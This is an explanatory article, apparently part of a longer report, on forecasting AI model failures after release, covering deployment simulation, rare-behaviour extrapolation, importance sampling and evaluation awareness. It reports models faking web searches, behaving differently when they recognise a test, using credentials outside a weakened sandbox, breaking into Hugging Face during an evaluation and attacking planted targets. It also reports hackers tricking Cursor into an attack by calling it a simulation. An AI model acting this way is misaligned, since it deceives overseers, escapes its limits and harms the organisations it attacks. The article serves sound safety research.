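The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they say they have since reduced. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator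 hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find unfamiliar failures. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later ran their search on a simulated release of that model.

Despite the paper's title, only the first set of these forecasts was made before GPT-5.4's release. Williams and colleagues registered that set in March 2026, and it didn't significantly beat either the hard test or the assumption of no change. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. This protects against choosing forecasts to fit the results, but it is a weaker test than publishing a forecast in the card. The comparisons for the earlier models were entirely retrospective.

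Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better. That would be accurate enough to catch a tenfold increase in misbehaviour but not to rank two similar models.

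### Failures too rare to appear in the test

A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. With 100 million conversations a day, the same failure would happen about ten times a day. OpenAI therefore recommends traditional tests for rare but severe dangers, and deployment simulation for the range of problems likely to appear in ordinary traffic.

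Another approach is to estimate the rare failures from the common ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. They call the chance that a given request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Most requests in a test have a tiny one, but the highest values tend to grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, then

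−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where the researchers fit the constants C and k to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of success (10⁻⁶) and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, the riskiest request in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could make that forecast without having seen a single harmful reply.

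Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 requests to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the settings they tried. That margin is wide, since a forecast of one in 1,000 counts as a success whether the truth is one in 100 or one in 10,000. The forecasts are still much better than a plain count of failures, which would often be zero. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

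Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence rather than the chance of any useful answer, because the former takes less compute. The forecasts also rely on the assumption that requests after release will be like those in the test. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it. The forecast covers a larger number of familiar requests, so it does not account for an attacker with a new method.

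Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one reply per request. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely reply, and at least once on 74% when they drew 10,000 replies to each request. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both gave harmful help on 1.6% of requests with a single reply, but were ten percentage points apart after 10,000.

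Part of that increase may come from the grader, because even rare false alarms add up over 10,000 replies.

Drawing 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies often, then weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

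estimated risk = average of (harmful? 1 or 0) × P(reply from original model) / P(reply from unsafe version)

For example, suppose 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated risk is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, the researchers would probably have seen no harmful ones. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

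The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, with no attempt at deception, could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. An exact estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of another.

### When the model recognises the test

All of these methods rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. Its behavior can differ if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that has learned what testers want to see may behave better when it detects signs of a test.

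Models can often recognise tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The traditional tests covered mathematics, coding, cheating and deception, and many had obvious clues such as exam-style questions. A safety test made of real conversations would probably be harder to recognise.

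A model that can identify a test when asked does not always mention being tested unprompted. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified nearly every mathematics problem as a test, but its reasoning while solving them never mentioned being tested for alignment. In tests of deception, its reasoning mentioned this 27% of the time.

Newer models more often mention that they may be being tested. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. Apollo Research, the outside tester that looks for deception, found them in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's runs at the high setting. OpenAI later saw more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Help Net Security, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude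 model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

The possible bias depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much it changes its behaviour:

test failure rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂

Here a is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, f₁ is its failure rate in those runs, and f₂ is its failure rate in the others. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, f₂ is the relevant rate after release. In the worst case, f₁ is zero and f₂ equals the test failure rate divided by (1 − a). A model that recognises half of its tests could then fail twice as often in use as in testing, and one that recognises 90% could fail ten times as often.

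Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its sandbox (the barrier meant to confine an agent) in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios where the sandbox had been deliberately weakened, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. If the whole improvement came from the model recognising that it was being tested, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognise the test and behave perfectly in about 85% of the scenarios, and behave like its predecessor in the rest. That seems unlikely, but test recognition could explain part of the fall.

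OpenAI compared Astra and Sol again after removing every task in which either model had voiced awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol on the remaining tasks, so voiced awareness doesn't seem to explain its lead.

The check can't remove awareness that a model doesn't voice. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for unvoiced awareness in six open models by applying a probe, a simple classifier, to the models' internal activity. Given one prompt from a test and one from a real conversation, each model's best probe identified which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's output for a prompt barely helped predict whether the model would voice any.

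Counts of how often models voice awareness of being tested may therefore be too low. The evidence is only suggestive, because the probes may partly have detected a difference in style between test questions and ordinary chat. But Heidari and colleagues found that pushing a model's internal activity in the "test" direction made it more likely to talk about being tested, which suggests that the probes picked up something relevant. They also cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model voiced this awareness so often.

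Awareness can also make a model behave worse, because it may take less care if it believes that nothing around it is real. The UK AI Security Institute raised this possibility about Astra's attacks on simulated targets. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment on this with the open model Qwen3-32B. The researchers pushed the model's internal activity towards or away from awareness and recorded whether it refused or complied, with 500 replies to each of 55 safety prompts at every setting. The paper's subtitle, "Capabilities Framing Predicts Compliance", suggests that a model is more willing to help when it thinks the test is about its abilities. The researchers chose the 55 prompts that had produced the most awareness, so the effect on a typical safety test is probably smaller.

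### What went wrong afterwards

Hackers exploited the same belief in a real attack in August 2026, when they convinced the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was only a simulation and used it to attack seven companies, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Cursor can run on models from several developers, and Mediasat doesn't name the one involved, so the attack can't be compared with a particular model card. Still, a refusal rate for openly malicious requests would have been a poor guide to this attack, because the hackers made their request look harmless.

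The US government's dispute with Anthropic over Claude Fable 5 is easier to compare with the model's card. If Anthropic was right that the dispute concerned only a potential narrow jailbreak, that jailbreak was consistent with the card, which had already reported narrow failures but no universal one. The card couldn't predict how seriously the government would take a narrow jailbreak. In its cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, which doesn't rule out less serious ones.

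Failures outside the tests have also changed what later cards contain. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Its September cards repeat the higher estimate. OpenAI created its test with planted targets only after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in more than half of cases.
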